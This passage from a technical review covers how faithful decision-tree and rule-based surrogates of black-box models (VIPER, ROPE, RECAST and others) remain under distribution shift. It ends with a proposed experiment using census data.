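In all three test runs, the network controlled the elevators. If the tree took over, its mistakes could lead to states that the network would rarely reach, so the tree would itself cause a shift. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with an algorithm called VIPER:

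1. Let the network control the system and record the states that occur.
2. Label each state with the network's choice of action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from these data that favours states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Train a CART tree on the sample, let the tree take control, and record the new states.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and finally keep the tree that performs best.

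VIPER's cart-pole tree earned the maximum reward. Its queries need no estimated input model, since the simulator generates the states that the tree encounters. An older method, DAgger, also collects states this way but does not favour those where a wrong action loses the most reward, and it produced trees about ten times as large. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to extract a tree from an agent before a language model explains the agent's behaviour. Collecting states in a simulator suits shifts caused by the tree's own actions, but it does not help with outside changes, such as new traffic, unless the simulator includes them.

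### Patients from a second provider

For their diabetes study, Bastani and colleagues had data from two healthcare providers, one with 578 patients and the other with 402. The two groups differed considerably in how doctors recorded diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | First provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified hyperlipidemia (high cholesterol) | 30% | 18% |
| Mixed hyperlipidemia (high cholesterol) | 2% | 19% |
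| Impaired fasting glucose | 1% | 10% |

They trained a separate random forest for the second provider and extracted a tree from it. Comparing the two trees helped them spot these differences. But they did not report how well the first tree agreed with the first forest on the second provider's patients, so the study gives no figure for fidelity on shifted data.

Mixed hyperlipidemia is an example of what such a test might have revealed. If the input model matched the diagnosis's frequency at the first provider, only about 20 of 1,000 queries at the root would include it. If the tree and the forest disagreed on every patient with this diagnosis, fidelity would fall by 2 percentage points at the first provider and 19 at the second. Running both models on the 402 patients would have shown whether they disagreed.

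### Surrogates built to withstand shifts

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed choosing a surrogate for its performance on the worst of many possible shifts. A shift δ moves every input x to x + δ, and Δ is the set of allowed shifts. They define Δ by two limits, one on the change to any single feature and one on the sum of the changes. The ideal surrogate E minimises

max over δ in Δ of the average loss between E(x + δ) and B(x + δ)

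where B is the original model. Finding the worst shift for the whole data set can be intractable, so their method, ROPE, uses an upper bound that lets every input have its own worst shift.

In the example with two correlated features, suppose both are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and each can shift by up to 0.2. The surrogate that tests x₁ fails on the 20% of inputs where the features lie within 0.2 of zero, because a shift can give them opposite signs. A surrogate that tests x₂ never fails, so ROPE selects it.

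To build sets of if-then rules, ROPE draws several random shifts, applies them to each training input, and has the original model label the shifted copies. It counts a rule as wrong for an input if the model gives any copy a different class from the rule's. The copies are synthetic queries, but they test rules under small changes and are not drawn from an estimate of the input distribution.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on three data sets, each with two groups: defendants from two states, students from two school districts, and patients from two counties. They used data from one group to build surrogates of a five-layer network, then measured fidelity on both groups. MUSE, one of the methods they compared, learns rules from the training data alone. LIME and SHAP fit linear models around individual inputs, using perturbed copies of them.

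| Method | Bail | Graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| SHAP | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
| ROPE, one rule set | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

MUSE lost the most fidelity on the new group in every case, and Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest this is likely because it relies on the training data. ROPE's single rule set, which is meant to cover a wider range of inputs, was 11, 1 and 6 points less faithful than MUSE on the original group but 2, 12 and 8 points more faithful on the new one. With several rule sets, each for a different cluster of inputs, ROPE was the most faithful on both groups.

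These are the most encouraging results for synthetic inputs on shifted data, but none of the surrogates was a decision tree, and the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the inputs. LIME and SHAP differ from MUSE in the form of the surrogate as well as in their use of perturbed inputs, and ROPE also has a different objective. Fidelity on the original group was measured on the same data used to build the surrogates, so part of each drop may be ordinary overfitting.

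### Studies from 2026 and the missing experiment

Two studies from 2026 come close to the necessary comparison. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on stroke patients who entered a trial up to March 1995. The language model GPT-6 Astra then made up inputs and, using only each model's answers to them, wrote a formula to imitate that model. Liu and Yang also fitted a simpler formula to each model's outputs on the training patients. On patients who entered the trial later, the formulas from made-up inputs had an average R² of 0.976 against the models, compared with 0.959 for the simpler formulas.

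The made-up inputs may have helped, but the formulas that used them were also longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42 for the comparison formulas. Liu and Yang report no fidelity figures for held-out patients from the earlier period, so we cannot tell whether the advantage grew under the shift or was already there.

Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, used counterfactual explanations to imitate models, as the Tree Reconstruction Attack does. They built the surrogates with census data from California in 2018 and tested them on data from Michigan in 2014. RECAST had the highest fidelity of the methods in this test, all of which used counterfactuals. In a separate experiment without that shift, RECAST had a clear advantage over a method that used no counterfactuals when there were few labelled inputs, but the advantage shrank as the number grew. RECAST's surrogates classify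 an input by its distance from typical examples of each class, so they are not trees either.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have grown the same kind of tree with and without synthetic inputs and measured both on shifted data. The census data that Bewley and colleagues used would suit such an experiment, since they cover every US state over five years. It could run as follows:

1. Train a network on one state and year, using a few hundred people in some runs and many thousands in others.
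2. Grow one tree from the training data with the network's labels, and others with queries from independent features, a mixture and a uniform distribution added.
3. Use the same learner and the same number of single-feature tests for every tree. This rules out longer tests as an explanation and avoids the bias in DrawInstance.
4. Measure each tree's fidelity on held-out people from the same state and year, on people from other states and years, and on uniformly random inputs.
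5. Repeat with many pairs of states and years, and treat each pair as one observation.

The key figure is the fidelity gain from queries on shifted data minus the gain on held-out data. If queries raise fidelity from 85% to 90% on shifted data and from 92% to 94% on held-out data, the gains are 5 and 2 points, so the queries reduce the drop in fidelity under the shift by 3 points. If both gains were 2 points, the tree would be a better copy of the network in general but no more robust to the shift.

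The experiment should also record the reach and fidelity of every leaf before and after the shift. That would show how much of any loss in fidelity comes from inputs moving to leaves with lower fidelity and how much comes from fidelity changing within leaves. Another tree, grown from real unlabelled inputs from the new state, would show roughly how much fidelity a better input model could recover.
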